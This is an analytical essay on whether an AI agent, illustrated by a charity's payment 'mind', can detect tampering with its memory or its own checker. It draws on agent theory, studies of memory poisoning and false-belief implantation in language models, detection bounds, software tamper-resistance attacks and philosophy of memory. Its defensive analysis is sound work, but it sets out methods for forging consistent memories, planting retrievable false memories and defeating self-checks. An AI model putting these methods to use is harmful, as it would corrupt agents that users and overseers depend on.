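Statement 2 extends the argument to reward-seeking agents such as AIXI, which in some environments stop exploring and settle into a routine that a program can compute. Making the agent explore more may not help, because it must still spend a growing share of its time collecting rewards by routine, and the same argument applies if an attacker can predict when it will do so. Some agents can't protect their history by encrypting it, because their environments give them no way to write to their own memory. If an agent can write to its memory, signed records are useful only if the attacker doesn't have the key.

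A knowledge-seeking agent, which chooses actions to learn as much as possible about its environment, seems to be safer. Suppose an attacker could always predict its next action. Two environments could then respond identically to the predicted actions but differently to some other action. The agent would never try that other action, so it would never learn which environment it was in. But Orseau had already shown that this kind of agent does eventually learn such things, so its actions can't always be predictable. Statement 3 is that an attacker can therefore alter the agent's history only finitely many times while keeping it consistent with both the policy and the clock.

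Orseau and Ring acknowledge a gap in this argument. An attacker might be able to turn the real history into a consistent false one by a mechanical rule, without predicting anything. Swapping every 0 and 1 wouldn't work, because the agent's first action is always the same, but they don't show that every other rule would fail. Even if the argument holds, "finitely many" could be large, and one successful forgery would be enough to steal £5,000.

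### Why random behavior can help

The knowledge-seeking agent is hard for others to predict but can still work out its own past actions. An agent that tosses coins is also hard to predict, but it can't check its history this way because it doesn't know how the coins should have landed. Orseau and Ring leave open how such an agent could verify its past.

They do prove, as Theorem 3, that random behavior can be better than any deterministic policy when someone controls the agent's memory. The attacker gives the agent no reward for the first two steps, leaves it with the same memory after each, and notes what it does at step 2. From then on, the agent earns 1 whenever it does anything else. If it repeats the action, it earns nothing and ends up with the same memory again. A deterministic agent always does the same thing with the same memory, so it repeats the action forever and earns nothing.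 An agent that tosses a coin between two actions earns an average of ½ per step. (For |A| possible actions, the paper gives the random agent's average as 1/|A|. The construction actually gives 1 − 1/|A|, which is the same for two actions, and the theorem holds either way.)

The coin-tossing agent resists the tampering without detecting it.

All of these agents take their memories at face value. Orseau and Ring also consider an agent that knows its memory may be false, and so doesn't even know how many steps have passed. To decide what kind of environment it is in, it needs the probability of finding itself with its present memory, m. For an agent that only watches, they propose:

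ρ\*(m) = Σ over environments q of [ w(q) · (1/Γ) · Σ of γ(t) over every step t at which q produces m ]

w(q) is the prior probability of the environment, γ(t) is the weight of step t, and Γ is the sum of the weights. Later steps must eventually count for less, because equal weights for infinitely many steps would have no finite sum. An environment is a more likely explanation of m if its prior probability is high and it produces m often or early. An agent that also acts faces a regress, because its past actions depended on earlier memories it no longer has. Orseau and Ring avoid this by treating all action sequences of the same length as equally likely, but they suspect there may be no perfect way to assign the probabilities.

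*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proposes a more practical arrangement, in which the agent has a large vulnerable memory and some secure memory that the environment can neither read nor change. Like the clock, the secure memory would be a reference outside the vulnerable memory, but it could hold more than a count of steps.

### Checking memories against one another

Ordinary minds can't recompute what they did in the past. People have no copy of their own policy, and the charity's mind learns from its diary, so even without tampering it might act differently today from how it acted in March. But its memories can still be checked against one another. A memory of a phone call on 3 March should fit with the trustee's travel plans, the phone bill and what the mind did on 4 March.

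Call two memories linked if one bears on whether the other is true. Suppose the mind's memories have 10,000 links, and that the attacker's edit has made 20 of them contradictory. The mind picks links at random, without keeping track of which it has already checked, and always recognizes a contradiction when it sees one. If there are L links and c contradictions, the chance of finding at least one in n checks is:

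1 − (1 − c/L)ⁿ

With 20 contradictions, each check has a 0.2% chance of finding one. Two hundred checks find at least one about 33% of the time, and 1,000 checks about 86% of the time. Reaching 95% takes about 1,500.

The mind is much more likely to find a contradiction if it knows which record to check. Suppose all 20 contradictions involve the record of 3 March, which has 40 links. If the mind checks five of those links at random, it has about a 97% chance of finding a contradiction. It therefore makes sense to check the records behind a payment just before the mind pays, instead of sampling its whole memory every night.

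Comparison is necessary because a false memory often looks normal on its own. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added false statements to the memory of a language-model assistant, for example that a user had 15 Spotify playlists when the real number was 20. The system's filter was good at catching hidden instructions, but it accepted all 360 false memories. To address this difficulty, *A-MemGuard*, a defense for such systems, retrieves related memories, compares the conclusions they lead to and treats disagreement as a warning (*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, 2026).

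A contradiction can expose a false memory only if the mind recalls the conflicting memories together. Karunanidhi's attacker could not delete anything, so the true memories were still in the store. But the false ones were worded like the questions the assistant would face, so it was more likely to retrieve them. They made up only 1.2% of the memory, yet accuracy fell from 85% to 30%.

A contradiction between two memories doesn't show which one is false. Trusting the version that most records support is risky, because an attacker can add several false records that agree. Karunanidhi planted each false answer in three different conversations. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that defenses based on content are unsound against attackers who can fabricate corroboration.

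### What a consistent forgery costs

A careful attacker looks for the contradictions first and removes them. For the same 10,000 links, this is how much it helps:

| Contradictions left | Chance of detection, 200 checks | Chance of detection, 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 86% |
| 5 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

The number of repairs depends on how often one repair creates another contradiction. If the attacker changes the record of the trustee's flight, for example, it may conflict with a hotel bill. If every two repairs create one new contradiction, the original 20 lead to 10 more, then 5, and so on, for about 40 repairs in all. If every repair creates at least one new contradiction, the attacker finishes only after rewriting everything connected to the lie. A lie with few links, such as a short phone call that nobody else heard, needs fewer repairs, as does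 one at the end of the diary, where nothing depends on it yet.

Experiments on language models give some idea of how much work it takes to make a false memory consistent. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Editing the model's internals one sentence at a time often implanted one consequence of the fact without the others. They did much better by describing a world in which the fact was true, with supporting evidence and consequences, and training the model on 40,000 documents set in that world, along with as many ordinary web pages.

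The model usually kept the resulting beliefs even when prompted to examine them. Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just learned something false and asked it to reason from first principles, but this weakened its belief only slightly. Four rounds of argument with another model usually didn't change its belief either. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length, longer reasoning made almost no difference. Qwen's reasoning mentioned that 350°F was the common advice, but it still chose 450°F. A warning and more time to think therefore do little to help a mind detect a false belief if the attacker has also changed the facts it would reason from.

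The same method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on 40,000 documents to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The false law conflicted with too much of what the model already knew for the training to overcome.

False beliefs created with fewer documents may be weaker. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a method that uses 200 to 500 documents per fact, where the comparison method used 10,000. The resulting belief did not survive repeated challenges in conversation. But the method also differs in stating the false fact in the model's prompt, so the number of documents may not explain the difference in strength.

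### Contradictions that nobody planted

So far, every contradiction has been the attacker's work. Real memories also contain wrong dates, misheard names and plans that someone later changed. Suppose innocent mistakes make 20 of the mind's 10,000 links contradictory, and an attacker's edit adds another 20. If the mind treats any contradiction as a sign of tampering, it gets these results:

| | Flagged if not tampered with | Flagged if tampered with | Probability of tampering after a flag, from a prior of 0.10% |
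|---|---|---|---|
| 200 checks | 33% | 55% | 0.17% |
| 1,000 checks | 86% | 98% | 0.11% |

More checking makes the alarm less informative, because a thorough search nearly always finds an innocent mistake. The mind should count contradictions instead. If it checks all 10,000 links and finds 40 contradictions when it expects 20, that is strong evidence that something has changed. If innocent mistakes are independent, they will produce 40 or more contradictions only about once in 20,000 times. But if the mind's normal number is really 30, they will do so about once in 20 times. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on how well the mind knows its normal error rate.

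A memory check can also mistake correct facts for contradictions. In *ConsistencyGate*, Zhang and Li (2026) had a language model compare each new fact with its existing memory and reject facts that lacked support. They wanted to catch the model's own errors, not an attacker's. They tested the check on facts from real conversations and on copies with one detail changed, such as a move from Germany instead of Sweden. The correct facts were already in memory, which should have made the task easier.

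Zhang and Li's percentages for the model Qwen2.5-32B imply that, on one set of long conversations, it rejected 35 of 50 false facts and 21 of 50 correct ones, so it was less than twice as likely to reject a false fact as a correct one. Zhang and Li attribute many of the wrong rejections to facts that the speakers had only implied or had spread over many turns. On shorter conversations that stated facts more directly, the model wrongly rejected only 3 of 41 correct facts, but it caught only 19 of 41 false ones. It was almost perfect on artificial examples with short, clear contexts, but Zhang and Li regard that result as an upper bound.

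An attacker can also exploit false alarms by planting harmless contradictions over several months, such as misspelled names and invoices dated a day late. This could raise the number of contradictions that the charity's mind regards as normal, and twenty more would then attract little attention.

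## Formal limits when the attacker can edit the checker

Searching memories for contradictions can reveal tampering only if the attacker has not altered the search. An attacker who can edit a mind's whole state can make it look exactly like the state of an untampered mind, or break the checker so that it never raises an alarm.

### Same state, same verdict

Suppose that minds at two charities each remember the second trustee approving a £5,000 payment by phone on 3 March. The first mind's memory is true. At the other charity the trustee never rang, but an attacker has overwritten the mind's whole state to match the first mind's bit for bit. An inside check can use only that state, so it works the same way in both minds. If it returns "not tampered" it misses the attack, and if it returns "tampered" it raises a false alarm about the real approval. A randomised check may give different verdicts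 on different runs, but the chance of an alarm is the same in both minds. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because both minds would have it. If the attacker also controls the evidence that arrives later, the two minds stay identical even when they ring the trustee.

This argument is elementary reasoning and not a theorem from the literature. It also extends to imperfect forgeries. Write U(s) for the probability that an untampered mind is in state s, and T(s) for the probability that a tampered mind is. The total variation distance between the two distributions is half the sum of the differences:

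TV = ½ · Σ over all states s of |T(s) − U(s)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no state can occur in both. Now take any check, and let A be the set of states that it flags. Its detection rate d is the total of T(s) over A, and its false-positive rate f is the total of U(s) over A, so:

d − f = Σ over states s in A of [T(s) − U(s)]

This sum is largest when A contains exactly the states that are more likely after tampering than without it, and then it equals TV. So for every check:

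d ≤ f + TV

A randomized check is an average of deterministic checks, so the same limit applies to it. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) use the same inequality to bound how well any detector can distinguish machine-written text from human writing. They derive it from Le Cam's lemma, a standard result in statistics.

With a false-positive rate of 1% and a TV of 0.10, a check can detect at most 11% of tampering cases. It reaches that limit if, for example, two diary records share a timestamp in 1% of untampered minds and 11% of tampered ones, and nothing else differs. If the prior probability of tampering is 1 in 1,000, finding such a pair raises it to about 1.1%. Often a check can't detect even 11% of cases. If the only difference is a feature that 40% of untampered minds and 50% of tampered minds have, TV is still 0.10. But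 to keep the false-positive rate at 1%, the check can flag only one in forty of the minds with that feature, so it detects only 1.25% of tampering cases.

When tampering is as likely as not, the lowest average error any check can achieve is ½(1 − TV), which is 45% in these examples, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) derives this formula for AI-text detectors and points out that a cleverer detector can't remove the overlap between the distributions, because the overlap is a property of the evidence. Chakraborty and colleagues show that different evidence can reduce it, since TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as independent samples from the same source accumulate, unless the two distributions are identical.

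Suppose a company runs 30 copies of the mind for 30 charities, and an attacker has tampered with all of them or none. If the repeated timestamps occur independently across copies, the company could raise an alarm whenever at least two copies have them. This would detect about 86% of attacks, with false alarms about 4% of the time. A single mind can't get the same benefit by running its check 30 times, because it would read the same state each time. It needs new evidence that the attacker doesn't control.

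The attacker's aims can also give the mind some evidence. Suppose that on a given night 2% of untampered minds have a genuine approval for a payment this large, while an attacker always forges one. A check that flags every such approval will detect every attack, with a false-positive rate of 2%. If the prior probability of tampering is 1 in 1,000, a flag should raise the mind's estimate to nearly 5%, which may justify another phone call. But the check can't separate forged approvals from genuine ones if the states are otherwise the same.

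A small total variation distance between the tampered and untampered distributions guarantees that tampering is hard to detect. Detection can still be hard when the distance is large, because finding the difference might take more computation than the mind can do. Cryptographers have used this computational limit to design backdoors in trained models that no efficient test can find.

### A checker that always answers "clean"

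Breaking the checker is much easier than imitating an untampered state. The attacker can replace the nightly routine with one line that returns "not tampered". The mind's own detection rate is then zero, even if the diary is full of obvious forgeries and TV is close to 1. In that case, an outsider with a working checker could spot the attack immediately.

A checker that never raises an alarm may look suspicious. If a working checker raises a false alarm on 1% of nights, independently, it has less than a 1% chance of going 500 nights without one. The mind could also test the checker by planting a forgery of its own. To avoid detection, the attacker can keep the original routine and add an exception for the record of 3 March, much as Thompson's compiler translated nearly everything correctly. The checker will still raise false alarms and catch the planted forgeries. The mind would have to test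 that record to discover the exception.

The attacker may not even need to edit the checking routine. Many programs protect themselves by self-checksumming, which means they read their own code, calculate a short number from it and compare the result with the expected value. Some contain hundreds of overlapping checks, so that disabling one would trigger another. *A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance* (Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji, 2005) describes a way to defeat such checks without finding or understanding them.

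The attack exploits a processor's ability to distinguish between reading memory as data and fetching instructions to run. The attacker copied the original program, altered the program, and changed the operating system so that data reads went to the unaltered copy and instruction fetches went to the altered one. Every checksum the program calculated was therefore correct, but for code that wasn't running. On one kind of processor, this added only six machine instructions, which ran only when the computer had to look up a new memory location.

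This attack requires control of the operating system, which attackers are usually assumed to have when a program must protect itself on a hostile computer. The attack initially worked only on certain processors, but *Hardware-assisted circumvention of self-hashing software tamper resistance* (van Oorschot, Somayaji and Wurster, 2005) extended it to most general-purpose processors of the time.

*Strengthening Software Self-Checksumming via Self-Modifying Code* (2005) describes a way to detect the attack. The program changes one of its own instructions and then runs it. If the change reaches only the copy that the program reads, the old instruction runs, and the program can detect the difference. An attacker could respond by applying such changes to both copies. Wurster and colleagues expected this sort of contest to favor attackers, who can revise an attack faster than a software company can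 update programs already in use. Their alternatives rely on something outside the program, such as special hardware, a remote server or a trustworthy operating system.

The charity's mind has the same problem, because the file of values it reads may not be the copy its payment machinery uses. Powell (2019), in *Artificial Consciousness and Security*, similarly argues that an operating system can monitor changes to its own functions, but generally can't monitor changes to the instruments it uses to do so. He proposes a hierarchy of trust that starts from a separate hardware module.

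### What a limited attacker has to know

Matching the distribution of untampered states is difficult because the attacker has to get both the records and the relationships between them right. Suppose the diary mentions a call to the trustee on half of all days, and the phone log shows a call on exactly those days. An attacker who forges a day's entries with the right frequencies but chooses each one independently will create a mismatch half the time. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.5, and a check that compares the diary with the log will detect half of the forgeries with no false alarms.

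An attacker can avoid this work by restoring a genuine old state, much as Orseau and Ring's attacker cut the agent's memory short. If a trustee approved the invoice on Monday and withdrew the approval on Tuesday, the attacker can restore Monday night's backup. The attacker must then keep the mind from learning that Monday has passed.

A check that relies on a secret can help against an attacker who can write to the mind but can't read it. For example, the mind might add a hidden mark to its genuine records that a forger wouldn't know to copy. But a check inside the mind has to store its secret somewhere in the mind's state, so an attacker who can read everything will find the mark and the rule for making it.

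Randomness can help even if the attacker knows every possible check. Suppose there are ten checks and the attacker's forgery passes nine of them. If the mind always uses the same check, the attacker will make sure the forgery passes it. If the mind picks a check at random each night, it has a 10% chance of detecting the forgery on any one night and a 96% chance over 30 nights. This doesn't break the bound, because the forgery already differed from a genuine state, and random choice only prevents the attacker from planning around one check. Random choice stops working if the attacker can predict or edit the choices, or can make a forgery that passes all ten checks.

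### Cohen, Rice and checks that nobody has written yet

An attacker's hidden code has to recognize any new check the mind invents, and the mind has to recognize the hidden code. Both tasks are subject to formal limits on what one program can determine about another.

In *Computer Viruses* (1987), Cohen proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program is a virus. He defined a virus as a program that can infect others by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. Suppose a perfect detector, D, existed. Someone could write a program that runs D on its own code and infects other programs only if D returns "not a virus". If D returns "virus", the program infects nothing, and if D returns "not a virus", it spreads. D is wrong in both cases, so it can't be a perfect detector.

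The same argument works for the charity. Suppose D decides whether any given decision routine would ever pay an invoice with only one approval. An attacker can write a routine that runs D on its own code and makes such a payment exactly when D outputs "safe". The routine can get its own code by the same trick that lets a program print itself.

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is more general. It covers every property of what a program computes, except properties that all programs have or that none have. No program can decide such a property correctly in every case. For the charity, the reasoning goes as follows:

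1. Suppose a routine could always decide whether a program would approve an invoice with one signature.
2. Take any other program, P, and write a new program that first runs P in isolation and then approves such an invoice.
3. The new program approves the invoice only if P eventually stops.
4. The routine could therefore work out whether any program ever stops. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

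Particular attacks can still be caught despite these results. Cohen observes that a suitable detector can be built for any particular virus, although another virus can then evade that detector. For example, an attacker who knows a detector's alarm threshold can write a virus that stays below it. Rice's theorem also applies only to a program's behavior, not its text, so a mind with a reliable copy of its old checker can find every changed byte by comparing the two, even if it can't always work out what the changes do.

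The theorem means an attacker's hidden code can't correctly decide, for every new program, whether that program would expose it. Cohen used this idea against Thompson's compiler. He proposed rewriting the login program and the compiler so differently that no available program could tell, in the time the compiler takes to run, that they did the same job as the originals. The hidden code would then fail to recognize the new compiler and wouldn't copy itself into it.

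This gives the mind a reason to invent new checks, but they may still fail. The attacker's code only has to recognize the checks this mind actually writes, and those may resemble its old ones.

### Gödel, Löb and a system that vouches for itself

Two theorems in logic limit a mind's ability to check itself for tampering by proving that its own reasoning is sound. They apply to formal systems (sets of axioms and rules of proof that a computer can follow) that are strong enough to do ordinary arithmetic. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931 shows that if such a system is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, it can't prove its own consistency.

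Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 concerns a system's trust in its own proofs. Write Prov(P) for "the system can prove P". If the system can prove "if Prov(P), then P", Löb showed that it can already prove P. The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Assume that the system proves "if Prov(P), then P". Construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if Prov(L), then P".
2. Reasoning within the system, suppose Prov(L). Then the system can also prove "if Prov(L), then P", because that is equivalent to L. It can prove Prov(L) too, because it can verify its own proofs. Combining these gives Prov(P).
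3. By the assumption in step 1, Prov(P) implies P. The system has now proved "if Prov(L), then P".
4. But that sentence is equivalent to L, so the system has proved L, and it can therefore prove Prov(L).
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give P.

Gödel's result follows if P is "0 = 1". Then "if Prov(P), then P" amounts to the claim that the system never proves 0 = 1, and so is consistent. If the system could prove this, it could also prove 0 = 1.

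A mind that reasoned only by proof in such a system therefore couldn't prove that everything it proves is true. For any particular claim, it could prove "if I can prove this, it is true" only if it could already prove the claim. A proof of its own consistency would do little to rule out tampering anyway, because an attacker could make the mind's logic inconsistent, and an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including the statement that it is consistent.

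Neither theorem shows that tampering is undetectable, because consistency is different from freedom from tampering. A rule that requires one trustee is just as consistent as a rule that requires two, and a mind that nobody has touched can still have inconsistent beliefs. Most evidence of tampering, such as a diary that contradicts a phone bill, also doesn't depend on the mind first proving that its logic is consistent. A different system can also be used to prove the first one consistent. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of ordinary arithmetic using a principle that can't be proved within arithmetic. Anyone who relies on his proof has to trust that principle, just as a mind that relies on an outside anchor has to trust the anchor.

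### A small trusted routine can check a large untrusted one

A mind with a small routine that the attacker can't edit can sometimes use it to verify the answers of a much larger program that the attacker controls. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed this idea, called program checking, in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (1995). A program checker tests a program's answer for one input, and may run the program on other inputs to do so. If the program is correct on all inputs, the checker must almost always accept the answer. If the answer is wrong, the checker must almost always reject it. If the answer is right but the program is wrong on some other input, the checker may do either.

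The checker must also take less time than solving the problem would. Ergün, Kannan and Kumar explain in *Spot-Checkers* that this limit forces the checker to work differently from any correct program for the task. Without it, the checker could be a second copy of the program, with the same faults.

The encyclopedia article *Graph isomorphism problem* describes one of Blum and Kannan's examples, a checker for programs that compare networks. Suppose two banks each send the charity a list of which accounts have dealt with each other, but use different code names. The first list has the links A–B, B–C and C–D. The second has 1–3, 3–2 and 2–4. The mind wants to know whether the two lists could describe the same network. This could be hard with thousands of accounts, so the mind runs a large program, P, that an attacker may have edited.

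If P returns "yes", the trusted routine uses P to find out which accounts correspond. It marks account A in the first network and account 1 in the second, for example by attaching a distinctive pattern of extra links to each, and runs P to test whether the marked networks still match. If P returns "no", the routine marks a different account in the second network and runs P again. Once it has found a partner for A, it does the same for B, C and D, and might end up with A = 1, B = 3, C = 2 and D = 4. It then checks each link itself. If the networks don't match, no set of pairs will pass this check, whatever P returned.

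If P returns "no", there is no list of pairs to check, so the trusted routine tests P instead. It secretly picks one of the two networks at random, shuffles its account names and runs P to check whether the result matches the first network. If the two networks are different, a correct program will always return "yes" for a shuffled copy of the first and "no" for a shuffled copy of the second.

But these two networks have the same structure, since each is a chain of four accounts. A shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other, so P cannot determine which one the routine chose. A program that has falsely returned "no" will therefore fail each test half the time, and its chance of passing 20 tests in a row is about one in a million. Even unlimited computing power wouldn't improve those odds, because the total variation distance between the two kinds of question is zero.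 The test relies on the same indistinguishability that prevents the mind from detecting a perfect forgery.

The test verifies P's answer but doesn't establish whether anyone has tampered with P. An attacker could have rewritten most of P, and the routine would still accept a correct answer. The mind would then have resisted the tampering without detecting it, and that resistance may be all it needs before making a payment.

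The trusted part is the routine, the coin and the machinery that runs them. If the attacker can see how the coin lands, P can pass every test. An attacker who can edit the routine can make it accept anything. Keeping the trusted part small gives the mind less to protect. Designs that use a small trusted store to check a large untrusted memory rely on the same advantage.

Program checking also requires a question with a definite right answer, and checking that answer must be easier than finding it. The charity's mind could use it for some calculations, but not to decide whether one trustee's approval should be enough. If an attacker has changed that value, the mind will still pay the invoice even if a program answers every factual question correctly.

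## Philosophical arguments about trusting one's own memory and values

Bertrand Russell, in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), imagined that the world sprang into existence five minutes ago, with people who "remembered" a past that never happened. His point was that everything involved in remembering happens in the present. Someone who remembers yesterday's breakfast has certain images and a feeling of belief today, and these could be exactly the same if there had been no breakfast and no yesterday. So nobody can prove that an event took place just by examining the memory of it.

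Russell did not take the hypothesis seriously. He thought it was logically tenable, like all sceptical hypotheses, but uninteresting. Norman Malcolm argued that it was not even logically possible, and James Cornman replied that it was. *On remembering an unreal past* (1966) argues that if people seem to remember certain events and records of them also exist, it is contradictory to suppose that the events never occurred. That is hard to accept for single events. If an attacker writes the trustee's call of 3 March into both the diary and the phone log, the charity's mind has a memory and a matching record of a call that nobody made.

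The hypothesis also doesn't show how likely it is that our memories are false. A world that began five minutes ago could contain exactly the memories we have now, so any reason to believe the world is older must come from something other than those memories. Tampering is different because attackers have motives and methods, and a mind can have specific evidence that an attacker has tampered with it.

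### Why memory can't vouch for itself

The obvious way to test a memory is by its track record, but the test itself relies on memory. The charity's mind could check 100 things it remembers, find that 97 are true, and conclude that its memory is about 97% reliable. Even if it checks each one against a bank statement, it must remember how to read the statement, why the bank is a good source, and how the earlier checks came out.

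Alston discussed this problem in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). The track-record argument is circular because the mind relies on memory to believe the premises. An ordinary circular argument includes its conclusion among its premises, but no premise here states that memory is reliable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Epistemic Circularity*, nobody can likewise show that perception, introspection or reasoning is reliable without relying on it at some point.

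Alston thought a circular argument for memory's reliability could still support its conclusion. If memory is in fact reliable, he held, the beliefs it produces can be justified before anyone has proved its reliability, and can then be used as evidence for it. But he recognised that someone who trusted a crystal ball could use the ball to confirm its own record. *Why Worry About Epistemic Circularity?* argues that accepting circular arguments causes more serious problems than Alston thought. This dispute hardly matters for detecting tampering, because an attacker can also forge memories of 100 successful checks, and the argument would still conclude that memory is reliable.

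Lemos (2009), in *Common Sense and Reliability I*, describes a sceptical argument from circularity. The sceptic claims that we can know things from memory only if we know that memory is reliable, that only a non-circular argument could satisfactorily establish this, and that no such argument exists. Lemos defends the common-sense tradition, which takes it as given that we know many things from memory. A common reply to the sceptic is to reject the first premise. If people had to certify every source before using it, they could never begin, because they would need a source to do the certifying.

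Tyler Burge develops this reply in *Content Preservation* (1993). A mathematician at step 20 of a proof relies on remembering step 3, but "my memory is reliable" is not a step in the proof. Memory keeps the earlier result available, and the mathematician is entitled to use it without an argument unless there is reason for doubt. Crispin Wright, in *Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?* (2004), allows a person to take something for granted in an inquiry if there is no sufficient reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would rest on assumptions that are no more secure, and memory normally meets both conditions.

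Russell's hypothesis doesn't defeat these entitlements, because a bare possibility is not a reason to think that memory is failing. But if the charity's hosting company reports that an intruder was able to write to the diary between 2 and 3 a.m. on 4 March, the mind has a reason to doubt every record the intruder could have changed. Burge's condition and the first of Wright's then both fail for those records, though the mind can go on trusting the others. It can't dismiss the report on the grounds that everyone has to trust memory.

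### Deferring to a later self

If a mind can't be sure of its present memory, perhaps it can rely on the opinions it will have later, when it has seen more. Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, from *Belief and the Will* (1984), requires a rational person to defer to their own future opinions:

P(A, given that my later probability for A will be r) = r

Someone who knows that tomorrow's weather report will leave them 80% confident of rain should already be 80% confident. Van Fraassen supported this principle with a betting argument. Suppose the charity's mind is 1% confident that the second trustee approved the invoice, but knows that an attacker will raise its confidence to 90% tonight. Today it thinks 1p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if she approved, so it sells one at that price. Tomorrow it will think 90p is fair and buy an identical ticket. The payouts cancel out, so the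 mind loses 89p whether or not she approved.

The mind could avoid this loss by becoming 90% confident today, but it would then hold the belief the attacker wants before the attack has happened. Briggs argues in *Distorted Reflection* (2009) that some bets that guarantee a loss show that a person's beliefs are incoherent, while others show only that the person doubts their future self. In David Christensen's 1991 example, someone expects to take a drug that makes people confident they can fly. It would be absurd for them to conclude now that they will be able to fly. Van Fraassen (1995) noted that most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgment when he heard the Sirens. Van Fraassen defended a more general version of the principle without using the betting argument.

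Frank Arntzenius described a case in which nobody reasons badly at any point. In *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection* (2003), a traveler is going to Shangri-La, and the guardians toss a fair coin to choose the road. If it lands heads, she goes by the mountains and keeps her memories of them. If it lands tails, she goes by the sea, but as she arrives the guardians replace her memories of the sea with memories of the mountains. She knows all this in advance. Her probabilities for heads should be:

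| Road taken | Before the toss | On the road | After arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountains (heads) | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Sea (tails) | ½ | 0 | ½ |

On the road she can see which way she is going. After arrival she remembers mountains, and she would remember them whichever way the coin had landed, so Bayes' theorem gives:

P(heads, given a memory of mountains) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 1) = ½

A traveler on the mountain road therefore knows that the coin landed heads and that she will soon be only 50% sure of it. The reflection principle would require her to be 50% sure already, while she is looking at the mountains. No one tampers with her memory, but she loses her certainty because she knows that she would have the same memory if someone had tampered with it.

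Both travelers will believe that they really remember the mountains, though the one who came by sea only seems to. Advising people to stay certain if their memories are genuine therefore gives neither traveler a way to find out whether they are. This is a problem for the objection that the traveler who came through the mountains may stay certain because her genuine memory is better evidence.

The answer is ½ only because the coin is fair. If the guardians sent only 1 traveler in 1,000 by sea, everyone who remembered mountains should be 99.9% sure of having seen them. If they used a fair coin but the false memories took hold in only 90% of sea travelers, a memory of mountains would raise the probability of heads only to about 53%. People in ordinary life are like travelers whose chance of having false memories is 1 in 1,000 or less, but for a mind that has just learned of a break-in, the chance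 may be much closer to one half.

Spohn (2023) writes that philosophers now know that the reflection principle holds only under restrictions. Roughly, someone should defer to their later self if that self will have learned something true, forgotten nothing relevant and reasoned correctly. A mind checking itself today is the later self of yesterday's mind, so it needs to know whether it meets these conditions. Its confidence doesn't help it find out, because an edited mind may be just as confident.

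### When the checker may be damaged

A drug that impairs reasoning is a harder problem than a false memory, because the person must use the impaired reasoning to decide what to do about it. Elga's *Lucky to Be Rational* describes a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that can ruin people's judgment while they feel fine. Elga argues that she should become much less confident in her calculation. Philosophers call the altitude reading higher-order evidence, because it is evidence about how well she is thinking rather than how much fuel she has.

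Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, imagines an experiment with a drug that makes 80% of people almost always get simple logic puzzles wrong, though they notice nothing. A subject learns that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and correctly concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then tell him that they had put the drug in his coffee. He doesn't know whether he is in the other 20%.

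The subject could argue that his answer is obviously right, that the drug would have made him get it wrong, and that he must therefore be immune. Christensen points out that this argument isn't circular in the usual ways, since it neither assumes immunity as a premise nor uses a rule of logic that works only for immune people. But susceptible subjects can make the same argument for their wrong answers, and they do so with complete confidence. Christensen concludes that the subject must *bracket* his reasons, which means setting them aside, at least partly, even if they are conclusive. If he sets them aside completely, he can estimate his chance of being right from what he knows about the drug:

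P(right) ≈ 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

Christensen reports that people disagree about how confident the subject should be. Some think he should be at most 20% confident, some think he should stay fully confident, and others think his confidence should be somewhere in between.

The charity's mind can apply the same reasoning to its checker. Suppose that after a break-in it thinks there is a 50% chance that someone altered its diary. When working, its checker detects 90% of alterations and wrongly flags 1% of unaltered diaries. If a working checker returned "not tampered", the probability of tampering would fall to about 9%. But suppose the mind also learns that, whether or not the intruder altered the diary, there is an 80% chance they made the checker always return "not tampered". The same result then lowers the probability only to about 45%. The mind can't get back to 9% by reasoning that the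 checker must be working because it found nothing wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2022) describes two ways of resisting this conclusion. Defenders of the *steadfast* view think that a person who has reasoned correctly may keep the belief and dismiss the doubt. *Level-splitters* think the person should keep the belief but accept that it is probably irrational. A level-splitting pilot would believe that she has enough fuel while also believing that her evidence probably doesn't support this. Sophie Horowitz objects that the pilot could repeat this for many calculations, count each answer as correct, and conclude from her perfect record that she was never impaired. This is the same track-record argument, but the pilot has a specific reason not to trust her record.

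In the steadfast view's favor, anyone who reasoned correctly and then gives up the answer moves further from the truth. But suppose that 80 of 100 subjects in Christensen's experiment get the puzzle wrong. A standard way to score confidence is to square its distance from the truth, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. If all 100 subjects are 99% confident, their average score is about 0.78. If they are all 20% confident, it is 0.16. The 20 immune subjects do worse by doubting themselves, but none of the 100 can tell which group they are in. That seems a good enough reason for a mind with a suspect checker to lower its confidence, even if philosophers still disagree about what its evidence supports.

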